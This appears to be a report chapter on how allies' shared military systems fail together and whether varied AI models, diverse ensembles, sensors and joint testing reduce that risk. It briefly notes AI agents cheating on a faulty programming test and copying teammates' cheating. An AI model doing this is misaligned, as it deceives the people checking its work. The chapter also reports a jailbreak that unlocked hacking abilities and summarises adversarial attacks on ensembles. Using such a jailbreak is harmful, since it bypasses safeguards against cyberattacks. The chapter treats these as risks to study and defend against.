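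CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after sending it out, and Windows machines that came online later were not affected. Some machines that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to download the replacement, so CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) gave their owners a workaround. About 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. A headquarters that lost its planning software in a battle could not wait that long, even if the supplier had already fixed the fault.

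Customers who ran Falcon on several operating systems kept some of their machines working. According to CrowdStrike, the update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or two older versions of Windows. This is weak evidence that variety limits failures, since CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file only to Windows machines. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea more directly by comparing the recorded vulnerabilities of 11 operating systems over about 15 years, and found that several combinations shared few of them. Changing supplier may help less with AI models, given how far the errors of different companies' language models overlapped in experiments.

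### A Patriot fault that an ally found first

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system that several allies also operate. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, traces the failure to the system's clock.

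When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, its computer predicts where the object will appear next and searches only that area. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it was switched on. It lost a little precision whenever it converted this count for use in calculations, and the error grew with the count. After eight hours of running, the search area was off by about 55 metres. After 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, enough to miss a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its search area was off by almost 700 metres.

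Israeli commanders had already found the problem by using data recorders, which American commanders had refused to attach to their own Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israelis gave the US Army data that showed the drift, and the Army released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery that long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

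This case supports the argument for sharing one system, since Israeli data led to a correction for every user. But the correction reached Dhahran 15 days after the first report. In the meantime, a clear instruction to restart the system every few hours would have been enough, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. The Army could now send such a correction electronically, but officials could still dismiss an ally's report as the result of unusual use, as they did in 1991. *Machine Failing* (2024), which also uses the Dhahran attack as an example, argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from military operators only in the final tests, too late to change the basic design.

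### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. The coalition had up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four other nations to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

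The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. As the Tornado began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

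*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, lists several contributory causes. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only link to headquarters ran through a neighbouring battery.

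The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. One Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. According to the military's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

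This is close to the invented case of the headquarters officer who takes five matching reports of lorries as confirmation. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. It is less clear how much of this agreement came from a common fault and how much from a cascade, because the command centre had already heard from the first battery when it made its own mistake. The military's summary did not explain why the crews mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

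Hawley (2017) gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. A psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, he attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. There was no incoming missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley also describes how a precaution taken after the first shootdown failed to prevent the second. Commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to the military's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch.

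### One battery or a shared design

Branko Ruzic wrote in Small Wars Journal that the fault in the 2003 Tornado case lay in a single battery's identification system, whereas a fault in an AI model would be present in every node that runs it. His point about AI models is sound, but his account of the Tornado fault does not fit the inquiries' findings.

Some causes of the Tornado's loss were local, including the silent transponder, the missing codes and the delayed communications equipment. But the ministry calls the classification criteria generic, so other batteries presumably used them too. Crews also shared training that taught them to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found that this crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Another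 crew with the same equipment problems might well have fired.

In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* argued that a broken or switched-off transponder was an unlikely explanation for three separate incidents. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery, recalled in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that its crew saw false missile tracks. Some were friendly aircraft, and others matched nothing in the sky. The British inquiry later found that a transponder fault had contributed to the loss of the Tornado, so the newspaper had discounted that explanation too quickly.

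The number of incidents is weak evidence by itself, because even very rare, unrelated errors could have produced two shootdowns. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The rate was about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* points out that there were so few real missiles that the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. An AI warning system that almost never mislabels an aircraft could have the same problem in a war with few enemy aircraft and many friendly ones.

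Patriot's history provides better evidence for a shared design. An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that logic reasonable for Safeguard but too "brittle" for the lower, more crowded airspace in which Patriot operates. He warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley would naturally remember a warning that came true, but the board also criticised the largely automatic way of operating and noted that the coded radio query had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

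Military AI can also inherit assumptions when an army adapts a base model built for civilian work. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that Patriot's automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack than in a war where the coalition soon controlled the air and most of what the radars detected was friendly. When a war differs from the one a system was designed for, every copy of the system encounters the unfamiliar conditions at about the same time.

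AI changes two things that Ruzic's comparison leaves out. Engineers could read Patriot's criteria and narrow them to the missiles Iraq had. A neural network has no readable list of criteria, so its developers would have to retrain it and then check that they had not introduced new mistakes. Faults can also spread faster now. In 1991 Patriot software had to be transported by air and ground, while the CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines in 78 minutes.

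After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the American Patriot units, barred all of them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the order, Hawley writes, in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop.

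### The F-35 inspections of October 2018

The F-35 is an American fighter jet that three US services and several allies fly. On 28 September 2018 one crashed in South Carolina. Investigators suspected a fuel tube in the engine, a part common to all three versions of the aircraft. On 11 October the office that runs the F-35 programme announced that American and foreign operators had suspended flights to inspect every jet, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military, Foreign Operators Ground Their F-35s*.

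The suspension was less uniform than announced. Britain stopped some flights but continued its trials on the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth. Israel, which had already used its F-35s in combat, paused to inspect them. Italy had fewer than ten jets and had already finished checking them. Because each country controlled its own flying, their responses differed even though all three owned the same type of aircraft.

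By 15 October, more than 80% of the jets could fly again, and spare parts were available for about half of the rest, according to Marine Corps Times' *Most F-35s return to flight operations after fuel tube problem* (2018). The newspaper estimated that about 60 aircraft had the suspect tube. The Pentagon later told GAO that 117 did, about 40% of the world's F-35s at the time (The Japan Times, 2019). GAO confirmed that a manufacturing defect had caused the tube to rupture in flight, which cut the engine's power.

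The F-35 fleet recovered quickly because most of the jets had a different tube, and mechanics could see which one a jet had by looking. A ministry can't check an AI product so easily, because the product's name may not reveal which base model it uses. Even though the F-35 tube was a visible part, the early count of affected jets was only about half the true number. Allies without good records could easily miscount the systems built on a flawed base model.

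Shared repairs can create another bottleneck. According to GAO, the US services, eight partner nations and other buyers draw F-35 parts from one global pool. A defect can therefore make all of them need the same scarce part at once. A repaired AI model can be copied at almost no cost, but every ally would be waiting for the same scarce engineers to find the flaw and test the repair.

Only one F-35 crashed, but the precautionary grounding affected every country that flew the jet. The War Zone notes that a force can use other aircraft during a grounding only if it still has them, and that the US Marine Corps planned to replace all its other combat jets with F-35s. In wartime, commanders might decide to keep flying despite a known defect. The US Air Force had recently done something similar when it returned its B-1 bombers to operations before checking the ejection seats on all of them.

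If one army found that a paint pattern could hide tanks from an AI model it shared with allies, the others would have to stop relying on the model or accept the risk of using it. An enemy might benefit from revealing such a pattern publicly, because the allies could then lose confidence in the model everywhere, including in sectors where the enemy had no painted tanks.

### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

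On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, although they were still working, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

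The order reportedly followed an American company's warning about a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak was said to give users hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to block, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding" and said the order did not specify the national security concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter.

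The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it opened Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, less than three weeks after the original order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

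Allies had no say in these decisions. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access within days. The order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When access to Mythos 5 first resumed, only American organisations received it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

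The order named two products from one company, so an ally could in principle have switched to a competitor. But in the same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. Two American suppliers may make different mistakes and still become unavailable together, because they are subject to the same government. NATO's Maven would have been less exposed, since it can run models with published weights on the alliance's own servers.

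Anthropic's American military users had already lost access to its models through a Pentagon decision. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security, the first time an American company had received that designation, and then replaced its models, including Claude in Maven. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were nevertheless reportedly helping the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to use Mythos in cyber operations. The label did not end all government use of the company's models, and in July the two sides were still fighting over it in court.

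The Pentagon's users had months to change models, whereas those who relied on Fable 5 had less than a day. Maven could also run several suppliers' models, which made the change easier. But even after an orderly replacement, users have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and habits from the old one may mislead them.

### Lost access and wrong output

The table compares the cases by what users shared and whether they could tell that something was wrong.

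| Case | What users shared | What happened | Obvious at once | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software on Windows | Computers crashed | Yes | Other operating systems; quick withdrawal of the file |
| Patriot, 1991 | Tracking software | Radar searched the wrong area | No | Shorter running times; restarts |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classification criteria and training | Crews took aircraft for missiles | No | Limits on permission to fire |
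| F-35, 2018 | A fuel tube | One crash, then a pause in flights | Yes | Most jets had a different tube |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Models run by one company | Access ended | Yes | Reversal of the order |
| Supply-chain label, 2026 | One company's models | The Pentagon changed suppliers | Yes | Other models; time to move |

When users lose access, they know it and can switch to whatever backup they have. The backup may be good enough even if it is less accurate or makes similar mistakes. Wrong output is harder to deal with because the system appears to work. The crews in both Patriot cases had no clear sign of an error until people had died. They needed an independent check on the output, and a second Patriot would have been a poor one because it might have made the same error.

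Fixing one problem can make the other worse. A coalition could protect itself against an export order by keeping copies of one model on every ally's own servers, but the same paint pattern would still fool every copy. It could instead rent different models from several American companies, which might reduce shared mistakes, but the US government could still cut off access to all of them.

Users can also lose access to a system once it is found to produce wrong output. This happened with Patriot in April 2003, when the Air Force restricted every unit after two shootdowns. If the reports of the jailbreak are right, the June 2026 order was similar, since a flaw that some users could have exploited led to a shutdown for all of them. Such decisions can be sensible, but they mean that a failure in one place can leave a whole coalition without a shared system.

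### Why memorable failures mislead

These cases can't show how often shared systems fail, because people investigate and remember the failures. CrowdStrike had successfully sent out several patterns of the same type before the one that failed, and the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft also stopped every missile they needed to. Sometimes nobody records the successes. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the US Army did not collect performance data on Patriot in 1991, so no one can say precisely how well it worked against Scuds. About 9% of launches left strong evidence of a destroyed target, but the rest were not necessarily misses.

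A well-known failure can also influence how people explain the next one. After a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Patriot was to blame. Anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a fighter jet instead, and official investigators had not yet reported their findings.

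People remember large failures better than small ones, which makes shared systems look worse than varied ones. Five identical systems have as many individual failures as five unrelated systems of the same quality, but the identical ones fail together and make the news, while the unrelated ones mostly fail one at a time and go unnoticed. A list of famous failures would then include only the identical systems. A coalition still has good reason to fear large failures more, because it may not survive one.

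The bias can also work in the other direction. A crashed computer or a grounded jet is easy to notice, but an army may never learn that its software overlooked a vehicle. If several allies' systems overlook the same vehicle, their reports will not contradict each other, and there will be no incident to investigate.

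## Measures against joint failure and what variety costs

Allies can make joint failure rarer or easier to notice and survive, but most measures work against one kind of failure and do little about another. A second supplier, for example, protects well against losing access to a model but helps little with an image that is hard for every model. The evidence comes from theory, past incidents and laboratory tests on small models, none of them military. Variety also costs money, takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy, so for some tasks a coalition may do better to share one good system.

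### National models behind a common interface

Allies can agree on a common report format and let each country choose the model that produces its reports. A flaw in one ally's model then affects only that ally's reports, which the other allies' reports may contradict.

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes how the coalition in Afghanistan, made up of more than three dozen countries, at first had computer networks that could barely communicate. Commanders lacked a common picture for intelligence and for coordinating artillery strikes, which slowed their decisions. NATO drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which later became the foundation for Federated Mission Networking. The countries could share a network without all using the same software to analyse the data it carried. Lin-Greenberg cautions, however, that connecting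 AI systems is a very different task from connecting networks.

A good interface carries false reports as easily as true ones, so it does nothing to stop a cascade. It can make a cascade easier to spot if each report names the sensor, the model version and the base model behind it. An officer who receives five matching reports of lorries could then see whether the reports came from five models or one.

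### Models with different origins

A ministry can ask bidders which base model, teacher models and training data they used, and prefer a product that differs from what its allies use. This need not mean accepting a worse product. Researchers call the models that do a task about equally well a Rashomon set, and a buyer can search that set for the model least like its allies' models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for simple linear models, attacks transfer better the more similar two models are. Tests on small neural networks gave consistent results. As the attacks grew stronger, the model that performed best under them was less and less similar to the one they targeted.

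Using models with different origins seems to help more against attacks and inherited traits than against ordinary mistakes. Attacks and inherited traits pass most easily between models that share a base model, but even models from different families often make the same mistakes. Different origins also help less against an enemy who has captured several dissimilar models.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows why separate fine-tuning of one base model is not enough. Let q be the chance that a model adapted from a given base model gets a given vehicle wrong. If five allies adapt the same base model, the chance that all five are wrong is the average of q⁵ over the base models they might have chosen. If each ally chooses its base model independently, that chance is the fifth power of the average q, which is never larger.

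Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes its adapted versions miss a certain vehicle half the time, and the other nine cause no misses. An ally that picks a base model at random has a 5% chance of missing the vehicle. If five allies choose their base models separately, all five will miss it about three times in 10 million. If they share one base model, the chance that all five miss it is 0.31%, or 3.1% if the shared model has the blind spot.

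### Blind spots that retraining can't remove

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely fail on the same input. Cohen and colleagues find that the answer depends on where the error comes from.

Sometimes the training data lacks the relevant cases. Suppose a new enemy vehicle appears in one of every 1,000 pictures that the allies collect. A random pool of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of not including the vehicle at all. With 3,000 pictures the chance is 5%, and with about 4,600 it is 1%. If the vehicle is missing from the pool, training more models on that pool will not supply the missing information.

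Cohen and colleagues prove that to reduce the chance that all the models fail on such an input to γ, any learning method needs, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Cutting that chance from one in 100 to one in 10,000 therefore takes about twice as much data. Guessing can't make up for the missing data. A model that is accurate overall can raise only a few false alarms, so even several models together can't flag everything they have never seen.

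The proof assumes that new pictures are random draws from the same source. If no allied drone has flown over the valley where the vehicle is parked, more pictures from the usual routes won't help. The allies would need to collect data somewhere else, or get it from a partner that already has.

Other errors come from chance events during training, such as the random starting values. Training again with a new random seed can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are stable in a particular sense. If two developers use the same seed but different training samples, their models must disagree about any given picture with probability at most ρ. If a single model is wrong about the picture with probability q, where q is below one half, and a developer trains k models on one sample with fresh seeds, then:

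chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

The limit on how often all the models are wrong together holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible training samples. With five models, q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the limit is 0.03% and holds for at least 90% of samples. If five allies installed copies of one model, all five would be wrong together 5% of the time.

Such stable methods need a lot of data. When the allies have enough to give each model its own sample, Cohen and colleagues consider doing so more efficient. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed joint failure rate than two copies of one model trained on everything. This result assumes that the learning method could in principle find a perfect classifier, which rules out mislabelled pictures. Splitting the data also leaves each ally with a weaker model. The paper contains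 no experiments and covers only yes-or-no classification, so the size of these effects in a real recognition model is unknown. Still, it gives allies a good reason not to pool all their pictures for training.

### Ensembles trained to be different

An ally can also run several models and combine their answers, but ordinary ensembles of this kind offer little protection against an attacker. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a standard attack found inputs that fooled every member of an ensemble whose members shared one design. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intruders on computer networks, ordinary ensembles did worse on average than some single models against attacks transferred from other models.

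Researchers have therefore tried to train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ADP, which rewards the members for agreeing on the right label while spreading their remaining confidence over different wrong ones. For a picture of a tank, one model's second guess might be a lorry and another's a bus. The hope is that no single change to the picture would push them all to the same wrong answer.

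An ADP ensemble reportedly kept an accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against an attacker who could change each pixel by 1% of the brightness range. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the released models under the same limit. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps instead of ten cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to zero. The original tests had mostly stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensemble defences, one of which fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

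Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach in *DVERGE*, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their method slightly alters a picture of, say, a lorry until one model's internal features match those of a tank. It then trains the other models to call the altered picture a lorry, and repeats this for each model in turn. Each model learns to resist the changes that fool the others, though it may keep weaknesses of its own. In a three-model ensemble, 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP.

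That figure matters most for a coalition whose enemy has captured one model. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was still quite low against an attacker who knew all the models.

*TRS* (2021) adds a second condition. Two models with similar gradients are easy to fool together, but gradients that are at right angles for one picture can line up for a slightly different one. TRS therefore also penalises steep gradients in the neighbourhood of each picture:

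penalty = a × |cosine between the two gradients| + b × steepness of both gradients at the worst nearby point

The weights a and b set how much each part counts. With only the first part, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero under a 50-step attack, so the second part was essential. The table shows accuracy under the same attack when the attacker knew every model.

| Training method | Pixels change by up to 1% | Pixels change by up to 2% |
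|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The methods have improved, but doubling the change an attacker is allowed to make still removes most of the protection. The figures come from TRS's own developers, and tougher testing by outsiders might lower them, as happened with ADP. DVERGE also did better than TRS against a weaker, single-step attack.

Gradient masking is one reason early results mislead. Most attacks follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless to them without removing the underlying weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing checks would have exposed this problem in a newer ensemble defence. A ministry should therefore be sceptical of claims about diversity until an outside team with full access has tried hard to break the models.

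Diverse training also has drawbacks. DVERGE takes about as much computing as adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. Combining the two made the models less accurate on ordinary pictures than DVERGE alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that most methods for training diverse ensembles need a lot of computing power or considerably reduce accuracy. In the same paper, limiting how sharply each model responds to small changes made it harder to fool but also made the models more alike, so attacks transferred better between them. Five armies that each harden their own model in this way could therefore weaken the protection they get from having different ones.

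DVERGE would be awkward for a coalition to use across borders, because training each model requires pictures altered to fool the others. Allies could exchange the pictures and keep the models secret, but the pictures would show how to fool their models. The method is easier to use inside one country's system, but if all the models there learn from the same data, it would do little about a flaw in that data.

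### Different kinds of sensor

Paint that fools a colour camera may leave a tank's heat and radar reflection unchanged. The vehicle experiments used only ordinary cameras, so they can't show how much it would help to pair a camera with a heat or radar sensor.

How the sensors work together matters as much as how they differ. Lin-Greenberg describes an American exercise in which a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent another reconnaissance system for a closer look, and AI in a command system then chose a nearby destroyer to attack the ship. The second sensor could correct a wrong identification, but it looked only where the first had found something, so it would not have found a ship that the first missed. To catch missed targets, the sensors have to search independently, which takes more aircraft and more staff.

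Different sensors still miss some of the same things, such as a tank in a barn. The software that merges their readings can also be a common cause of failure. If it treats a radar contact as clutter whenever the camera sees nothing, the system will miss any target the camera misses, even if the radar detected it.

### Staged updates and rollback

In a staged update, one ally installs a new version while the others wait. An update like CrowdStrike's would then crash one ally's computers instead of everyone's. If the allies also keep the previous version ready, the affected ally can return to it.

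This works well for crashes, which are obvious within minutes. An update that makes a model slightly worse is much harder to catch. Suppose it adds an error on one vehicle in 1,000. An ally that tests it on 500 vehicles has a 39% chance of encountering the error, and someone still has to notice it. With 3,000 vehicles, the chance of encountering it rises to 95%.

Rolling back to an older version of a model doesn't help if that version has the same weakness, such as a backdoor in the base model or a vulnerability to the same paint pattern. Rollback also requires a copy that the ally can run itself. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could not have restored access to them by reverting to an older version of their own software.

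Delaying a fix also carries risk. The Patriot software correction reached Dhahran a day too late. Allies therefore need to agree in advance which fixes are urgent enough to install without waiting. The usual wait should apply to data files as well as software, since a faulty data file caused the CrowdStrike crash.

### Practised return to manual work

People can take over some tasks when a coalition loses a model or stops trusting it. Lin-Greenberg expects that poisoned data could force states back to manual analysis of targets, and notes that analysing imagery without AI takes much time and manpower. If an ally's drones take 20,000 pictures a day and an analyst can check 400, the ally needs 50 analysts. With only ten, it can check a fifth of the pictures, so it should decide before a war which ones matter most.

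Lin-Greenberg recommends that allies use AI in exercises and wargames to learn its limits. Organisers could also switch the AI off without warning and measure how much work the staff still complete. In a harder and more useful exercise, they would leave the system on, feed it a pattern that causes it to make errors, and time how long the staff take to notice.

Manual operation is a poor fallback for missile defence, where a crew may have about a minute to decide. It also doesn't make errors independent if the operators have all learned the same habits, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had.

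### Testing the allies' models together

An alliance could measure joint failures directly by testing all its members' models as one pool.

1. The allies agree on test cases with known answers, drawn from the tasks and conditions they expect in war. A neutral team keeps some of the cases secret so that nobody can train on them.
2. Each ally runs every case on the exact version it has deployed, with its usual instructions and alarm thresholds.
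3. The team records how many allies were wrong on each case and how many gave the same wrong answer. It then calculates the failure rate under the rule the coalition would use, such as a majority vote or a warning from any one ally.
4. The team counts how many different attacks it needs to break most of the pool, using the systemic adversarial robustness measure.

Suppose five models are each wrong on 5% of 5,000 cases, and all five are wrong on 20 of them. If their errors were independent, even one case that all five got wrong would turn up only about once in 640 tests of this size, so the 20 cases almost certainly have something in common. Analysts could check whether the cases show netting, come from the same batch of mislabelled pictures or use the same kind of camera.

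For the last step, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recommend counting how many attacks it takes to break each of several target shares of the pool, because one attack might break three allies' models while the last two each need their own. They also control for models that fail on the unaltered input, since these need no attack. An alliance should do the same, or it could mistake poor accuracy for shared weakness.

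The team could look for misalignment by including tasks that tempt a model to cheat, like the faulty programming test that Vaid used. The team should run the agents both alone and in a shared workspace, because agents that rarely cheated alone often copied a teammate's cheating.

The alliance would have to repeat the tests after major updates. It should also be careful about letting every ally retrain on the same failed cases. Doing so may fix those errors but make the models more alike, and their remaining errors may overlap more.

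### What secrecy would prevent

Allies would resist parts of this plan. Lin-Greenberg explains that raw data can reveal how a country gathers intelligence and what its sensors can't detect. Governments also worry about leaks and how partners will use what they receive. During the Vietnam War, American officials limited what they told South Vietnam because they feared sympathisers would pass it to the North. A list of pictures that fool an ally's air defences would be more sensitive than most intelligence.

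Allies could still count joint failures. For tasks such as classifying objects in satellite images, Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several parties' data while keeping each party's data hidden. Counting shared errors would be a simpler use. The calculation could reveal only the cases that all five allies got wrong, so no ally would learn about the others' separate mistakes. But nobody could then see which pairs of allies have the most similar weaknesses.

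Counting attacks is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it requires full access to every model, which few governments or suppliers would grant. As a compromise, each ally could build attacks on its own model and send the altered pictures to the others, who would report how often their models were fooled. Yang and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between pairs of models in much this way. But the compromise would miss attacks designed on several models at once, so it would understate what an enemy with several captured models could do.

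Alternatively, the allies could place all the models in one guarded building. That would give the best test results, but a single spy there could steal them all.

### The case for sharing one system

Lin-Greenberg argues that AI could make allied operations harder even if it never malfunctions, because some allies will have good military AI and others will have little or none. He compares this to NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, when many members had few precision-guided bombs and often lacked the training to use them, so a few allies carried out most of the campaign. If every ally must develop its own model for the sake of variety, the poorest may end up without a useful one, whereas a shared model would let them contribute.

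He also expects data to be a bottleneck. An image classifier needs many pictures of missile sites to recognise them, and some allies are better placed than others to take those pictures. Even within the US military, drone video sits on separate networks in different formats. An ally that trains alone on a small collection could get a model that differs from its allies' models but performs poorly.

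Variety can also delay a response. When the Warsaw Pact modernised its forces in the 1970s, NATO's estimate of the time its leaders would have to agree on a response fell from a week to four days. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to shorten such periods further. If two national models give conflicting results about whether an attack has begun, the allies may spend much of the available time deciding which to believe.

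These are strong arguments for helping weaker allies and making data compatible, but weaker arguments for a single model. The problem in Kosovo was a shortage of weapons and training, and in Afghanistan it was that networks needed connecting. Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements, common data formats and protocols against data poisoning, but not a common model. He also warns that flawed data from one ally can spread through the whole alliance, and that enemies will look for the member with the weakest protection. His article predates NATO's purchase of Maven and draws on history and expert judgement, not measurements of AI systems.

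Money is a more direct argument for sharing systems. Poland's five-year contract for Maven is worth less than a quarter of the ceiling on the US Army's contract for the prototype. The comparison is rough, since the contracts cover different work and a ceiling is not actual spending, but it suggests why a medium-sized country would rather buy a finished platform than develop its own. Germany's preference for a national platform may also mean giving up some capability.

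Allies can avoid some of this expense by varying only the layer that causes the most concern. They could share a platform, a training course and a support contract but run two or three different recognition models on the platform. The shared platform could still cause joint failures, but a paint pattern that fooled one model would be less likely to fool all of them.

### When a different model adds nothing

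A less accurate model can make two allies' errors less correlated without making joint failure rarer. Suppose two allies run similar models on the same 1,000 vehicles, and each model is wrong about 50. The second ally then switches to a more unusual model that is wrong about 80.

| | Similar second model | Different but weaker second model |
|---|---|---|
| First ally wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Second ally wrong | 50 | 80 |
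| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Only one wrong | 60 | 90 |
| Error correlation | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The correlation falls by about a quarter, close to the best improvement that Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired language models from different families. Yet the number of vehicles that both allies get wrong stays the same. The second model makes more errors, so more of them can coincide with the first model's, and in the joint-failure formula this cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

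The coalition is worse off after the switch. The second ally makes 60% more mistakes than before when it works alone, and headquarters has 90 disagreements to resolve instead of 60. If the new model were wrong on only 60 vehicles and the correlation were still 0.27, shared errors would drop to about 17, which might justify the change. A ministry should therefore compare joint failure rates and treat a lower correlation as a reason to investigate further.

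### Which measures suit which failures

The table assumes that each measure works as intended. The entries on misalignment are the least certain, because most of the evidence concerns simple preferences or programming tasks.

| Measure | Hostile inputs | Data flaws | Misalignment | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common interfaces with national models | Help if the models have different weaknesses | Keep a training flaw in one ally's model, but not its false reports | Help if the models have different origins | Let other allies keep working |
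| Different base models and training data | Help most when the enemy has only one model | Help unless every dataset lacks the same cases | Reduce inherited traits, but agents can still copy each other | Help if the suppliers answer to different governments |
| Ensembles trained to be diverse | Partial protection, much weaker if the enemy knows every member | Little help if the members share data | Not tested | No help if one supplier provides every member |
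| Different kinds of sensor | Likely to help against paint, less against concealment | Help if the models learn from separate data | Little help | Help if each sensor has its own software |
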